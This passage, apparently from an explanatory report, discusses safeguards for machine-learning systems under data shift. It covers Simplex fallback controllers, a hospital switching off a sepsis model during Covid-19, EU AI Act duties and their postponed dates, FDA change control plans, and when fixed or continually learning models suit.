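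Simplex can also protect a machine while its complex controller changes. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) explains that engineers originally used the architecture to test new controllers safely and to update running controllers. The verified fallback doesn't change, so its safety proof still applies.

### Switching a model off

Sometimes the best response is to stop using the model. Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2021) describe one case in *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*. The University of Michigan Hospital used a widely used model from the software company Epic Systems to warn staff of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. During the Covid-19 pandemic, the hospital's patients changed, and the model began to raise false alerts. The hospital's committee for clinical AI deactivated it in April 2020.

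The model had learned how fever and other signs relate to bacterial sepsis, and a new virus that also causes fever changed that relationship. The hospital could switch the model off because doctors and nurses knew how to recognise sepsis without it. It would lose this option if staff lost the skill or stopped trusting their own judgment. Baier and colleagues warn in *Switching Scheme* that employees who work with automated systems tend over time to ignore information that contradicts the systems, even when that information is correct.

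### Rules in the European Union and the United States

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be accurate and robust throughout their life. They should cope as well as possible with errors and faults, including those from their surroundings. Developers may achieve this through technical redundancy, which can include "backup or fail-safe plans". The article doesn't require a second model, so a plan to return to human judgment could also count.

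The same article allows continued learning. Developers must eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs, and deal with any such feedback loops. Under Article 43, changes to a learning system don't require a new assessment if the provider defined them in advance and they were part of the original assessment and its documentation.

These duties don't apply yet. According to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, 2026), an amending law in force since 27 July 2026 postponed the rules for high-risk systems. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses that the Act itself lists, such as safety components in the electricity supply, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as lifts. An ordinary taxi-demand forecast would probably not be high-risk.

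In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets manufacturers of medical devices plan changes to their AI models in advance. Its guidance on "predetermined change control plans", which it finalised in December 2024 and reissued in August 2025, asks for three things:

1. a description of the planned changes
2. a protocol for developing, testing and introducing them
3. an assessment of their benefits and risks

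Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make the changes it covers without a new application for each one. The plan can cover both automatic and manual updates. But a sudden, unforeseen shift in the data may need a response outside the plan, and the manufacturer may then have to apply again. Including a tested fallback in the original application could reduce this problem.

### When each choice makes sense

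A fixed pair of models is a good choice if disturbances are short, normal conditions return, and true outcomes arrive quickly, especially when every new version needs an expensive review. The company should still test the pair with recorded storms, faulty data and restarts, and replace the complex model on a schedule that matches the slow drift in its data.

Continued learning is better if changes last and the new conditions supply enough reliable data. The company also needs stored copies of earlier versions, a way to detect bad data, and a test that a new version must pass before it takes over. Without these, scheduled retraining is safer than constant updates and may be just as accurate.

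If a wrong prediction could injure someone, a system with either kind of model also needs a safe action that doesn't depend on the prediction, such as stopping the machine or leaving the decision to trained staff.
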